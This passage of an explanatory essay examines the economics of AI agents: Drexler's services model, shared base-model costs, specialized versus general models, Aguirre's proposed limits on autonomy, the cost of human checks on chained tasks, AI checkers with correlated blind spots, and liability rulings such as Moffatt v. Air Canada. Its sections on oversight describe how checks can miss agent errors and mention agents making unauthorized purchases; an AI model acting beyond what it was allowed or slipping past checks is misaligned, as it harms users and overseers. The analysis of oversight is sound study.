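Drexler also distinguishes a system's knowledge from the tasks it performs. A good translation system needs knowledge of sport, chemistry and human motives because texts mention them, and competition will push developers to add more. The system still only turns one text into another, and its training keeps it to that task even though nobody has formally defined translation. Drexler leaves open how many tasks work this way. He thinks broad knowledge is harmless in a system that drives cars or plans a city's transport, but sees enormous risks if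 a company that runs itself uses the same knowledge to pursue profit without constraints.

Drexler argues that competition creates strong pressure for autonomy only where speed decides the outcome, as in missile defense or high-frequency trading. Strategic decisions take longer, and their quality matters more. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader can quickly pick one. Leaders can also approve fast responses in advance, as American nuclear planners did over decades. Drexler expects senior people to keep their authority because the risks of handing it over would grow as the benefits shrank. If he is right, pressure for autonomy is weakest for the decisions that draw on the widest knowledge.

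This argument is more convincing for a chief executive than for lower-level managers, who make thousands of moderately important decisions about prices and stock. For those decisions, the savings on wages still favor autonomy.

In his *Book Review* of the report on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander objected, much as Gwern had, that if a service that only writes plans is less effective than an agent, there will eventually be pressure to build the agent. He also pointed out that some tasks, such as planning a defense against nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from and need something like common sense. Drexler answers that a system with common sense can still be a service. But he concedes that AGI will probably be built unless someone actively prevents it, because many people want to build it and advanced services would make it easier.

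### Sharing the cost of a base model

Drexler's translation example was an early sign that one model could replace several narrow ones. Google had trained a single model to translate between 12 pairs of languages. It had no more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) than a model for one pair. It did nearly as well as the best single-pair models, so a company that wanted 12 translation services could build one model.

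More than four years after the report, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that base models had extended this saving to almost all work. He had understood Drexler to mean that developers would train a separate model from scratch for every task, though he allowed that Drexler may not have meant this. In Barnett's hypothetical example, developers could automate the economy by spending $1 trillion on each task separately, or by spending $999 billion once on a general model and then $1 billion to adapt it to each task.

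| Tasks automated | Built separately | Built on a shared model | Shared cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 2 | $2 trillion | $1.001 trillion | $500.5 billion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion | $100.9 billion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion | $11 billion |

For one task, the shared model costs the same as a separate system, but for ten tasks it costs far less than ten separate systems. It also changes which tasks are worth automating. If automating an eleventh task is worth $5 billion, nobody would spend $1 trillion on it, but a developer who already has a general model would spend $1 billion. Barnett therefore expects automation to come more suddenly than if each task were automated separately. He also expects only a few companies to make the leading base models, since few can afford the initial cost. Specialized systems would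 then be built from those few models and might inherit their faults.

The size of the saving depends on how much of the cost developers can share. If the general model cost $500 billion and each adaptation another $500 billion, ten tasks would cost $5.5 trillion, a saving of 45% instead of 90%. Barnett's argument is weakest here, because adapting a model to a job can involve much more than computing. Someone has to collect examples of good work, connect the model to the company's software, test it and decide who is responsible for its mistakes, and a hospital and a shipping company can share very little of that.

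Barnett still expects specialized systems, because general models cost more to run. A developer can start from a general model, tune it for translation and shrink it as far as quality allows. A system that did a chief executive's job would need so much breadth that shrinking it might not be worthwhile. His argument therefore supports general models more clearly than general products. Drexler later acknowledged that he had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, whereas one language model can translate, summarize and write code. He still saw no persuasive case for a single powerful agent, partly because general models are easy to adapt to narrow roles.

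### Heavy thinking without an agent

The shared model doesn't have to be an agent either. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares models such as GPT to forklifts. A person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion strongwoman, though the forklift has no aims of its own. GPT models learned mostly by predicting how a sequence continues, and many problems fit that form. For example, a good enough predictor that had read the past year's physics papers could write the next one. Such a model could supply nearly all of an agent's intelligence without being one itself.

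To build a stock-trading agent, a developer would add a small amount of further training and instructions to the predictor. Barak estimated that the predictor would account for 99.9% of the computing. He thinks most of the training has to be prediction because a model can't take trillions of training steps if it has to act and wait for a result each time. He doesn't argue that people must always stay involved, or that AI that never acts would bring the same economic benefits.

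One reader replied that developers can easily turn a predictor into an agent, and that competition pushes them to do so. Barak's estimate supports this objection. If the predictor takes 99.9% of the computing, a developer that already has one can make an agent with about a thousandth of the original computing. So even if intelligence and agency are separate, the computing needed to add agency would not stop a developer that wants to.

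The same reader argued that training a model on varied, difficult tasks makes it more capable and more of an agent. Some developers now train their general models this way. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot openly trained its K3 model to do well on tests for agents and tuned it for long tasks. A company that buys such a model for its broad knowledge also gets a capable agent, even if it didn't want one.

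### When a specialized model pays for itself

A company that uses AI doesn't pay Barnett's $999 billion. It pays a fee each time it uses a general model, and it can compare that fee with the cost of a specialized one. The number of uses needed to recover the investment is

cost of building the specialized model ÷ saving per use

If a specialized model costs $5 million and saves one cent per customer conversation, it pays for itself after 500 million conversations, a volume few companies reach.

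| Who builds the model | Conversations a year | Years to recover $5 million at 1 cent each | At 5 cents each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop | 120,000 | 4,167 | 833 |
| A large retailer | 10 million | 50 | 10 |
| A supplier of support agents | 104 million | 4.8 | 1 |

Fin, a support agent from the software company Intercom, handled over two million conversations a week when Intercom launched its own model in March 2026, according to VentureBeat. A supplier like Intercom can combine the conversations of thousands of shops, so each shop can use a specialized model that it could not justify building itself.

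Better results can matter more than lower running costs. Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation that its agent, Fin, resolves, so resolving two more in every hundred brings in about two cents per conversation, twice the saving in the example. But $5 million is probably too low a cost estimate for a company like Intercom, whose AI team has about 60 people and would exceed that in salaries alone each year if they averaged more than $83,000. The savings may also end early if a cheaper or better general model comes out. To recover $5 million in one year at Fin's volume, the specialized model would have to earn or save 4.8 cents per conversation.

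At low volumes the running cost hardly matters. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) puts the cost of 10,000 medical cases a year at $72 with a small tuned model, $110 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $128 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The largest saving, $56 a year, wouldn't pay for an afternoon of an engineer's time, though the paper calls the difference material. At the other extreme, *Multi-Model Synthetic Training for Mission-Critical Small Language Models* (2025) describes a small model for maritime intelligence that cuts an estimated yearly cost of $2.19 million to $8,400. A saving that large would recover $5 million in about two years and four months. But the model was only 75% accurate, and its errors could easily cost more than the computing saved.

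Private data is another reason to specialize. In *Announcing Fin Apex*, Intercom credits its results to billions of data points from past customer service, which its competitors can't get. It trained its model partly on whether customers' problems had really been resolved. Suppliers may also want to depend less on the companies that sell them models. Cursor, which makes a tool for programmers, buys models from Anthropic and OpenAI while competing with them, and The Decoder's *Cursor takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Composer 2* describes having its own model as a strategic necessity for Cursor.

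Connections to a company's systems favor narrow products, but not necessarily narrow models. A supplier that has built these connections can keep them when it changes models, so it has an advantage whichever model it uses.

### Specialized models against general ones

Several comparisons from 2026 show how much specialization helps. The support figures below come from VentureBeat, and the coding figures from Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester. Morano (2026) reports the legal result, for which Harvey, a legal AI supplier, tuned a general model on legal work. The medical figures come from *From Small to Large* (2026), which compares smaller general models with larger ones.

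| Work | Specialized or smaller model | General or larger model | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support, March | Fin Apex 1.0: 73.1% of issues resolved | GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5: 71.1%; Claude Sonnet 4.6: 69.6% | About a fifth as much for Apex |
| Coding, May | Cursor's Composer 2.5: above 60 on an index of coding tests | Claude Opus 4.7: 66; GPT-5.5: 65 | $0.07 a task, against $4.10 and $4.82 |
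| Legal tasks, June | GLM-5.1 tuned by Harvey: met 91.3% of grading criteria | GLM-5.1 before tuning: 85.3%; GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also scored below 91.3% | Not reported |
| Medical questions, November | DeepSeek V4 Flash: one point less accurate | GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.32 per thousand correct answers, against $3.29 |

Specialized models produced higher-quality results in support and law. In coding and medicine, the cheaper model was nearly as good at a fraction of the price. Whether the better model is worth the extra money depends on how much a mistake costs. In the medical comparison, the more expensive model gives about ten more correct answers per thousand questions for at most $3 more, or roughly 30 cents for each error avoided. Almost any medical error costs more than that, so the more expensive model is usually worth buying even at ten times the price.

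The choice is less clear for coding. A hundred tasks cost $403 more with Opus 4.7 than with Composer. If the index is a rough guide to the success rate, that buys at most six more successes, at $67 or more each. This is worth the money if each failure wastes two hours of a programmer's time, but not if a quick automatic test catches the failure and the programmer can run Composer again for seven cents.

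The three specialized models in the table are large, and their suppliers made them the way Barnett described, by adapting a general model that another company had paid to train. Intercom started from an open general model with hundreds of billions of parameters, which it declined to name. Composer 2.5 uses Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Harvey's model started as GLM-5.1, a general model with 754 billion parameters. The three models' success is evidence for specialized adaptation, but they would have been much more expensive to build without general models that anyone can download.

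Much smaller models can match general ones on simple, repeated tasks. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026), tuned models with under a billion parameters rivaled leading general models at relation extraction, which is identifying how people or things named in a text are connected. The small models run on an ordinary gaming graphics card. The general models had no tuning for the task, so the test shows how much a little training on the right examples helps. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) argues that agents spend much of their time on requests this simple. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends small models as the default, with large ones as a fallback for the hardest cases.

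That arrangement can save a lot of money. Suppose a small model costs one cent per request and a large one costs ten. Sending 100 requests to the large model costs $10, while sending it only the hardest ten and the rest to the small model costs $1.90. Fin has gone further and now uses nine models, with separate ones for jobs such as detecting the customer's language, ranking documents, writing the answer and deciding when to call a person. This looks a lot like Drexler's services, inside a product that does one kind of work.

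Using a different leading general model for each kind of work gains much less. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* found that the best single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 97.6% of the top score on each of 14 benchmarks. Picking the best model for each benchmark would add only 2.4 points, and choosing between two models was enough to get all of that gain. A company with varied work and modest volumes might reasonably buy just one general model.

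A specialized model's lead may not last. In 2024, Harvey reported that its own legal models could produce 74% of an expert lawyer's finished work, more than any leading general model. Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) shows that general models had risen from 60% to 90% on the same benchmark by February 2026. According to Sacra's *Harvey pivots to legal workflow OS*, Harvey scrapped its custom model after general ones overtook it, and concentrated on combining outside models with law firms' documents and tools. In June 2026, it tuned GLM-5.1 and moved ahead again, on a newer test. It may have to specialize again with each new generation of general models.

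According to The Decoder, Cursor is working with SpaceX and xAI to train a much larger successor to Composer 2.5 from scratch, using ten times as much compute. If Cursor uses that model only for programming, revenue from programming has to cover its entire cost. A business with enough volume may be able to afford that, but it gives up the saving that Barnett described. Cursor would therefore have a strong reason to find other uses for the model.

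### Keeping the properties apart

The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that if narrow products do well in the market, people might lose little by giving up the most general and autonomous systems. He defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. By intelligence he means competence at cognitive tasks, and he counts long-range planning as part of autonomy, so his definition also covers long horizons. He wants governments to prevent systems that combine all three properties at or above the level of top human experts.

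Aguirre worries least about systems with only one of these properties, such as a bot that bids in auctions, a small language model that can chat about anything, or AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go but could do nothing else. He also accepts systems with two of the properties, such as a brilliant general adviser that never acts, though he thinks they carry more risk and need careful management. Companies could also combine several limited components into a general and capable system, as long as people can follow what it does and stay in control.

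In the "Engineering the future" section of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that "we may lose surprisingly little" by stopping at powerful AI tools, which would speed up the work that physicists and biologists already do. Some of the most capable systems, such as those that recognize speech or make scientific predictions, are already narrow. He admits that cures for diseases would take longer, which he considers a real loss, and he expects that many people would still lose their jobs.

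The strongest objection comes from Aguirre's own account of why companies want AGI, which is that it can "directly, one-for-one, replace workers". He writes that these companies think nobody will pay thousands of dollars a year for a productivity tool, but that an employer will pay that much to replace a worker. Wages make up a large part of a world economy of about $100 trillion, so even a fraction of them would be worth trillions a year. The companies that hoped to sell AGI might therefore lose a great deal without it, even if society lost little. Aguirre doesn't expect companies to stop pursuing AGI on their own, so he proposes legal limits on computing power and strict liability for the most dangerous systems.

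But replacing a worker doesn't always take all three properties. Aguirre quotes the startup investor Y Combinator, which is looking for companies that build vertical agents to "automate the work entirely". Like a self-driving truck, these agents would need autonomy and skill but little generality. The limits he proposes would cost employers most in jobs that mix many kinds of work, such as management consulting. An employer could combine narrow agents to do such a job, but Aguirre would require a person to stay in control of the combined system, and paying that person would reduce the employer's savings.

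## How does the cost of checking work limit the length of the tasks delegated?

The cost of keeping a person in control depends on how often that person checks the work. Checking every step of a 50-step task takes 50 checks, compared with one for checking only the result. Checking less often saves time, but an early mistake can then spoil everything that follows. The length of the tasks a company delegates therefore depends on how reliable the AI is and how much each check costs.

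### One check at the end

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) treat work as a fixed sequence of steps and let a company choose how to do each one. In a manual step, a person works without AI. In an augmented step, AI does the work and a person checks the output. In an automated step, AI does the work and passes the output to another AI step without a check. A chain is a series of automated steps that ends with an augmented one. For example, a data scientist might define a business question, then have AI fetch the data, analyze it and draft a report. The data scientist would check only the report before presenting the findings.

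If the output is wrong, the AI tries again until it passes. When a check takes 10 minutes and AI gets a step right 90% of the time, the step takes 10 ÷ 0.9 = 11.1 minutes of human time on average. Two such steps with a check after each take 22.2 minutes. As a chain they succeed together only 81% of the time, but they take 10 ÷ 0.81 = 12.3 minutes because each attempt needs only one check. In general,

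expected human time = time for the final check ÷ product of the steps' success rates

where the time for the check includes writing the request. Demirer and colleagues apply this formula to a workflow with three steps. The times below are in their units, which could be minutes.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to request and check one AI attempt | AI success rate | Expected time with AI, checked separately |
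|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

Having AI do all three steps in a chain takes less time than assigning each step to either a person or AI, whichever takes less time on that step. The chain succeeds about 26% of the time, so at 4 minutes per attempt it takes an average of 4 ÷ 0.2565 = 15.6 minutes. Assigning the steps separately gives steps 1 and 2 to a person and step 3 to AI, for a total of 35.4 minutes.

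The faster plan gives step 2 to AI, even though a person does that step in about half the time. If a person did step 2, AI's work on step 1 would need its own 25-minute check. When AI does both steps, the short check at the end covers step 1 as well. Without that saving, the chain wouldn't be worthwhile, since chaining only steps 2 and 3 takes 14.8 minutes, compared with 10.4 for doing them separately.

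The example assumes that a 4-minute final check will reveal mistakes in step 1, which would take 25 minutes to check directly. This is plausible if bad data produces an absurd chart, but less so if it produces a convincing report with the wrong conclusion. The chain takes longer than the obvious plan once the final check takes more than about 9 minutes. If the person had to check all three steps in full on every attempt, the chain would take about 127 minutes.

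### The best length for a chain

Demirer and colleagues don't calculate a best length, but one follows from their formula if all the steps are alike. The calculation here is an illustration and not a result from their paper. Suppose AI gets each step right with probability q, and a check costs the same however long the chain is. A chain of n steps then costs

cost of the check ÷ (n × qⁿ)

for each step. Adding a step spreads the check over more work but makes failure more likely. The cost per step is lowest at n = 1 ÷ (−ln q), where ln is the natural logarithm, which is about 20 steps at q = 0.95 and 100 at q = 0.99. The cost of the check does not appear in the answer. If the check costs twice as much, the company pays twice as much per step and may return to manual work, but the best length of a chain stays the same.

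The result changes when longer work takes longer to check. Suppose a person spends a fixed 10 minutes on each check, plus one minute reading each step, so a chain of n steps takes 10 + n minutes to check.

| Success rate per step | Best length, 10-minute check | Human minutes per step | Best length, check of 10 + n minutes | Human minutes per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | 1.39 | 10 | 3.34 |
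| 99% | 100 | 0.27 | 27 | 1.80 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 0.03 | 95 | 1.22 |

Better AI models therefore lengthen tasks much less when checking time grows with the work. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 0.1% makes the best chain 50 times longer if checking time is fixed, but less than 10 times longer if it grows with the chain. Human time per step also levels off, because reading each step still takes one minute. If checking time had no fixed part, the best chain would be a single step.

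Demirer and colleagues mention in a footnote that the cost of checking could grow with the length of a chain. They argue that chaining would still save time as long as the extra checking for a step took less time than doing that step separately. This is right about whether chains are worthwhile, but it doesn't address how much shorter they would be if longer chains needed more checking. Some checks, such as running a set of software tests, take about the same effort regardless of length, but a lawyer who has to read everything an agent wrote has more to check as the work gets longer.

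### More autonomy without more breadth

In this model, autonomy and task length rise together because only the last step in each chain of steps is checked. When the best length rises from 27 steps to 95, the number of unchecked steps rises from 26 to 94.

A longer chain of steps doesn't necessarily require a more general agent, because all the steps can belong to one workflow. The data scientist's AI has to find data, analyze it and write about it, but it doesn't have to answer a shop's customers. Chaining does reward a supplier for filling gaps within a workflow. In the three-step example, the company would be left with the 35.4-minute plan if the agent couldn't attempt step 2, but the total would fall to 15.6 minutes if the agent succeeded at that step only 30% of the time. A narrow agent can fill such gaps if its maker covers the neighboring steps.

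The order of the steps also limits how long a chain of AI steps can be. Demirer and colleagues compare two arrangements of a four-step task in which AI does two steps fairly well and two badly. When the good and bad steps alternate, the fastest plan uses no AI and takes 28 minutes. When the two good steps are next to each other, AI does both as a chain and the total falls to about 24 minutes. A company whose work keeps returning to a person may therefore have little demand for autonomous agents, even if AI could do half the steps.

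Delegation can also increase suddenly. Demirer and colleagues give a two-step example in which the AI's general quality ranges from 0 to 1. Below 0.5, the company uses no AI. From 0.5 to about 0.92, it uses AI only for the easier step, and the human time needed falls slowly from 14 minutes to just over 10. Above 0.92, it chains both steps, and the time falls to 4.5 minutes at 0.99. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, where small improvements can abruptly switch a worker between no delegation, delegation with checks and delegation without them. A long period with little delegation is therefore weak evidence that buyers don't want it.

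### Imperfect checks and related failures

The chaining model assumes that the final check catches every error. This assumption matters a lot because, when a check costs the same for any chain length, the cheapest chain succeeds only about 37% of the time, and the person has to reject most of what the AI produces. If the check caught only 90% of faulty outputs and each step succeeded 99% of the time, about 15% of the 100-step outputs that passed would still be wrong. Splitting the same work into ten chains of ten steps would reduce the chance of an error somewhere in the accepted work to about 10%, but it would require far more checks.

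The model also assumes that steps fail independently, so a step is as likely to succeed in a long chain as in a short one. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) tested this by giving two openly available AI models the same task at two lengths. In all four experiments, the models did the first steps, which both versions shared, less accurately when the task had twice as many steps. The task was artificial, and longer lists in the prompt seemed to cause the largest part of the drop. If the same happens in office work, the best chains are shorter than the formula suggests.

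A debate about METR's time horizons also concerns whether failures are independent. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that agents might have a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human. Success rates would then fall exponentially with task length, as they do in a chain of identical steps. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have an 80% chance of completing a task of about 19 minutes, roughly a third of the length. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found a larger difference, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

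According to Zhao, Ord has since concluded that the chance of failure probably declines as a task goes on. But Zhao proves that horizon curves alone can't establish this. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the chance of failure stays constant within each task, because the long tasks an agent completes are mostly easy ones. A deployer who can tell easy work from hard work could delegate the easy work in long chains and the hard work in short ones.

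Demirer and colleagues assume that AI attempts are free, as they would be under a flat subscription. They say that charging for each step would not change the forces in their model, but it could change the best length considerably. If each AI step cost as much as a minute of the worker's time, the calculation would be the same as for the check of 10 + n minutes, and the best length at 99% would fall from 100 steps to 27.

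The loss from a failure also depends on what happens next. In the chaining model, the whole chain is rerun, but a person who can find and repair the fault would lose less and could delegate a longer chain. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, the worker redoes the task by hand after finding an error, so a failure on a long task can create a lot of extra work.

### Looking for chains in real work

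Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions of their model. They used O\*NET, a US database of about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations, and a catalogue of 13,482 business process steps from APQC, a productivity organization. To see which tasks people already gave to AI, they used Anthropic's records of conversations with its chatbot, Claude.

| Prediction | Occupations in O\*NET | Business processes from APQC |
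|---|---|---|
| Steps done by AI come in runs | Average run of 1.45 steps, longer than in random orderings | Average run of 1.16 steps, also longer than random |
| AI does a step more often if it does a neighboring one | 4 to 6 percentage points more often, after controls | Too little data to test |
| AI does less where the steps that suit it are scattered | No clear effect | Clear effect in the predicted direction |

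These results fit the model, but the data don't record whether anyone checked the work between two AI steps. A run of two could be a chain or two augmented steps with a check after each. Neighboring tasks also tend to resemble each other, so AI might do both simply because it is good at that kind of work. Controls for occupation and type of activity reduced the effect of neighbors by about half. Demirer and colleagues describe their findings as associations, not proof of cause.

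Each dataset has a weakness. O\*NET doesn't give the order of tasks, so a language model, GPT-5-mini, supplied it. The results held up under ten alternative prompts, and the method recovered known orders fairly well in other data. APQC's processes have an order recorded by practitioners, but AI use had to be inferred by matching each step to the most similar O\*NET task. Because many steps had no good match, only 4% of APQC steps were marked as done by AI, compared with 13% in O\*NET. The evidence on scattered steps comes entirely from the APQC data.

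The short average runs are also a poor guide to current agents, because the usage data come from chatbot conversations that Anthropic published in 2025.

### When the check costs too much

In the chaining model, a company always pays for the final check. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, consider what happens when it isn't willing to. They compare two costs for every task. The cost to automate falls as computing power and data grow. The cost to verify depends on people:

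cost to verify = checker's wage × time until the result is known ÷ checker's experience

A programmer learns of some errors in milliseconds, while an investor in a startup may wait years to learn whether a decision was right. Catalini and colleagues count this entire wait as part of the cost of checking because the checker remains responsible for the outcome. Experience helps experts foresee the result, but they charge more. If a senior checker works twice as fast as a junior one and earns three times as much per hour, the check costs 50% more.

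A company automates a task when AI costs less than the human wage, and it can verify the result when the check fits its budget. These two conditions give four zones. The examples for the two human zones are illustrative.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: a mathematical proof | Runaway risk zone: a long-term corporate strategy |
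| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone: repairing a leaking pipe | Pure tacit zone: mentoring a young colleague |

Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. The gap is only a rough measure of risk because it doesn't account for how much the two groups of tasks overlap. If agents can do 70% of tasks and people can verify 60%, the gap is 10 points, but the runaway risk zone, where agents can do the tasks but people can't verify them, could contain anywhere from 10% to 40% of all tasks. They acknowledge that the size of this zone is what matters.

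They expect the gap to widen for two reasons. Computing power can grow much faster than the supply of expert time, and people learn to judge work partly by doing it. If AI takes over the routine work of junior employees, fewer of them become experts. In the paper's simplified equations, halving the time people spend practicing eventually halves their experience and doubles the cost of each check. Simulated practice and tools that make an agent's actions easier to follow could make up for some of the loss.

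Catalini and colleagues predict that companies will deploy agents in the runaway risk zone anyway. A company gains the full savings from unchecked work but may bear only part of the harm, depending on its liability. Long tasks are especially likely to fall in this zone because their results often take longer to appear. When checking is expensive, a company that insists on it will delegate shorter tasks or keep the work with people, while one that gives up on checking can delegate tasks of any length, which raises both horizon and autonomy.

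The prediction is a theoretical result, and the paper doesn't estimate how much work falls into each zone. It is most convincing where losses are delayed or fall on outsiders. A company that bears its own losses has good reason to keep a task with people if unchecked AI would be too risky, as the rule for dropping checks on refunds and contracts showed. Companies already rely on human work that nobody can verify for years, such as corporate strategy. They manage by looking at people's past decisions and tying pay to results. An agent could build a record too, although a new version of its base model might make that record a poor guide to its future decisions.

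### Using AI to check AI

AI could also do some of the checking, which would weaken the claim that human time sets the limit. Suppose an AI summary cuts the person's reading time from one minute per step to six seconds. In the earlier example, with a 99% success rate, the best chain grows from 27 steps to about 62, and human time per step falls from 1.8 minutes to about half a minute. This assumes the person still catches every error using the summary.

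Catalini and colleagues object that an AI checker may have the same blind spots as the AI that did the work. The company would then see more verified work while its real error rate rose. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes are correlated, especially among accurate models and those from the same developer. In tests with medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even when they weren't told which model had written each answer.

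A checker from another developer catches more errors but still misses many. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two fresh reviews by the model that had written the material caught 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of these with a review by a different model raised the figure to 56.7%. This was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than from mixing models.

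Other results differ on how often AI checkers make the same errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared checkers based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Their errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks, which suggests that combining them would catch many more mistakes. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge, and paying for each supplier's better model didn't remove the correlation. The overlap probably depends on the work, so deployers would have to measure it on their own tasks.

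A second checker still helps when its errors are moderately correlated with the first's, but it helps less. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.25 between the errors of two models that judged the same claims. Suppose each checker misses 20% of faulty outputs, and the company relies on these checkers alone for the 62-step chains above.

| AI checkers | Faulty outputs that every checker misses | Accepted outputs that are wrong |
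|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 14.7% |
| Two, correlation of 0.25 | 8% | 6.5% |
| Two, independent errors | 4% | 3.3% |

The second checker removes more than half of the remaining errors. But a company that assumes the checkers' errors are independent would expect a 3.3% error rate and get about twice that. Catalini and colleagues assume that shared errors make AI checking much more harmful than these figures suggest. The evidence supports trusting AI checks less than their number suggests, but not giving them up.

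Adding a human checker doesn't remove every shared blind spot. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that both people and AI models had the most trouble detecting omissions, since a missing step gives the reader nothing to notice. A list of required items can help because the checker then knows what to look for. Some checks don't rely on an AI model's judgment at all, such as a program that verifies each line of a mathematical proof.

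Where no such check exists, a company can have AI examine everything and people examine a small sample, as the shop could with its refunds. If the company uses two AI checkers, the sample has to include outputs that both accepted, not just those on which they disagreed, because both checkers can miss the same errors.

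## How does liability affect what an agent is allowed to do?

Some errors get past every checker, and someone has to pay for the harm. Tort law, which covers harm outside a contract, determines whom the victim can sue. Contracts can shift the cost between companies, and insurers may take on part of it. Parties in four roles could end up paying for an agent's mistake, although one company often fills several of them.

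| Party | What it controls | Why it might have to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the base model | Training, safety tests, terms of use | The model was a defective component of the agent |
| Supplier of the agent | Instructions, tools, updates | The agent was defective or broke a promise in the contract |
| Deployer | Permissions, approvals, monitoring | It was careless, or the agent misled its customers |
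| User | Requests, passwords, payment details | A bank's or shop's terms leave the loss with the user |

### From a chatbot's promise to an agent's purchase

The best-known ruling against a deployer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Moffatt relied on this and booked full-price flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back. The chatbot's reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot's reply was misleading but refused the refund.

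Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "a remarkable submission". Rivers held the airline responsible for everything on its website and saw no reason why customers should check one part of it against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

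The decision doesn't make deployers liable for every mistake. Moffatt won by proving negligent misrepresentation, which requires a failure to take reasonable care that a statement is accurate. A company with evidence of thorough testing might have done better. Air Canada also relied on the terms of its tariff but never gave the tribunal the relevant part, and Rivers didn't have to decide whether those terms could have protected it. Courts don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal's decision.

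Rivers said it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or an ordinary web page. The airline would probably also have lost if an employee had given the wrong answer. This kind of liability makes errors expensive without penalizing autonomy itself, so a deployer could reduce its liability by using an agent that makes fewer mistakes than its staff.

Liability's effect on autonomy also depends on how many victims pursue claims. Suppose an employee could check each answer about fares for $5. If every wrong answer cost the airline $650.88, the check would pay for itself when more than about one answer in 130 was wrong. But Moffatt's dispute lasted 15 months, and most customers would give up sooner. If one in 20 pursued a claim, a wrong answer would cost the airline about $33 on average, and the check would pay for itself only if more than 15% of answers were wrong. A cheaper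 solution would be to have the chatbot link to the fare policy without describing it.

On June 9, 2026, the Regional Court of Munich reached a similar result against a much larger deployer, holding Google directly liable for false claims in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. According to *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026), the summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps, a connection that none of the cited sources made. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court rejected this defense and treated the summaries as Google's own statements. A warning to users also doesn't help the people a false statement is about. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) compares the dispute to the old distinction between a phone company, which isn't liable for what callers say, and a newspaper, which is liable for what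 it prints.

Both cases concern statements, and responsibility is less clear when an agent spends money. In June 2026, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* described the question as wide open. TSG's *Agentic AI Raises Liability Issues* quotes Mike Lozanoff, a payments executive at JPMorgan Chase, who wondered whether an agent could "hallucinate and buy something we didn't tell it to buy" and said it wasn't clear who would have to fix that. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank later warned, on October 13, 2026, that customers who give an agent their login details would bear any losses.

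### Who decided, and was the use intended?

Liability affects an agent's autonomy mainly because courts ask who made a decision and how carefully. A court can examine an employee's approval of a payment, but if nobody approved it, the court has to look at earlier decisions about the agent's permissions, testing and monitoring. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected behavior as foreseeable and see it as evidence of poor safeguards. Deployers therefore have a reason to document their controls, and a person's approval is a familiar kind of evidence.

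Negligence law may leave some victims uncompensated. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne questions whether negligence law is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that an agent harms outsiders. Suppose a careful deployer's agent causes $1 million of harm once in a million actions. Under negligence, the victim may have to bear that loss. Under strict liability, which applies even to careful companies, the deployer would face an expected cost of $1 per action. The deployer might then stop running the agent unattended if it saves 50 cents per action, but not if it saves $5.

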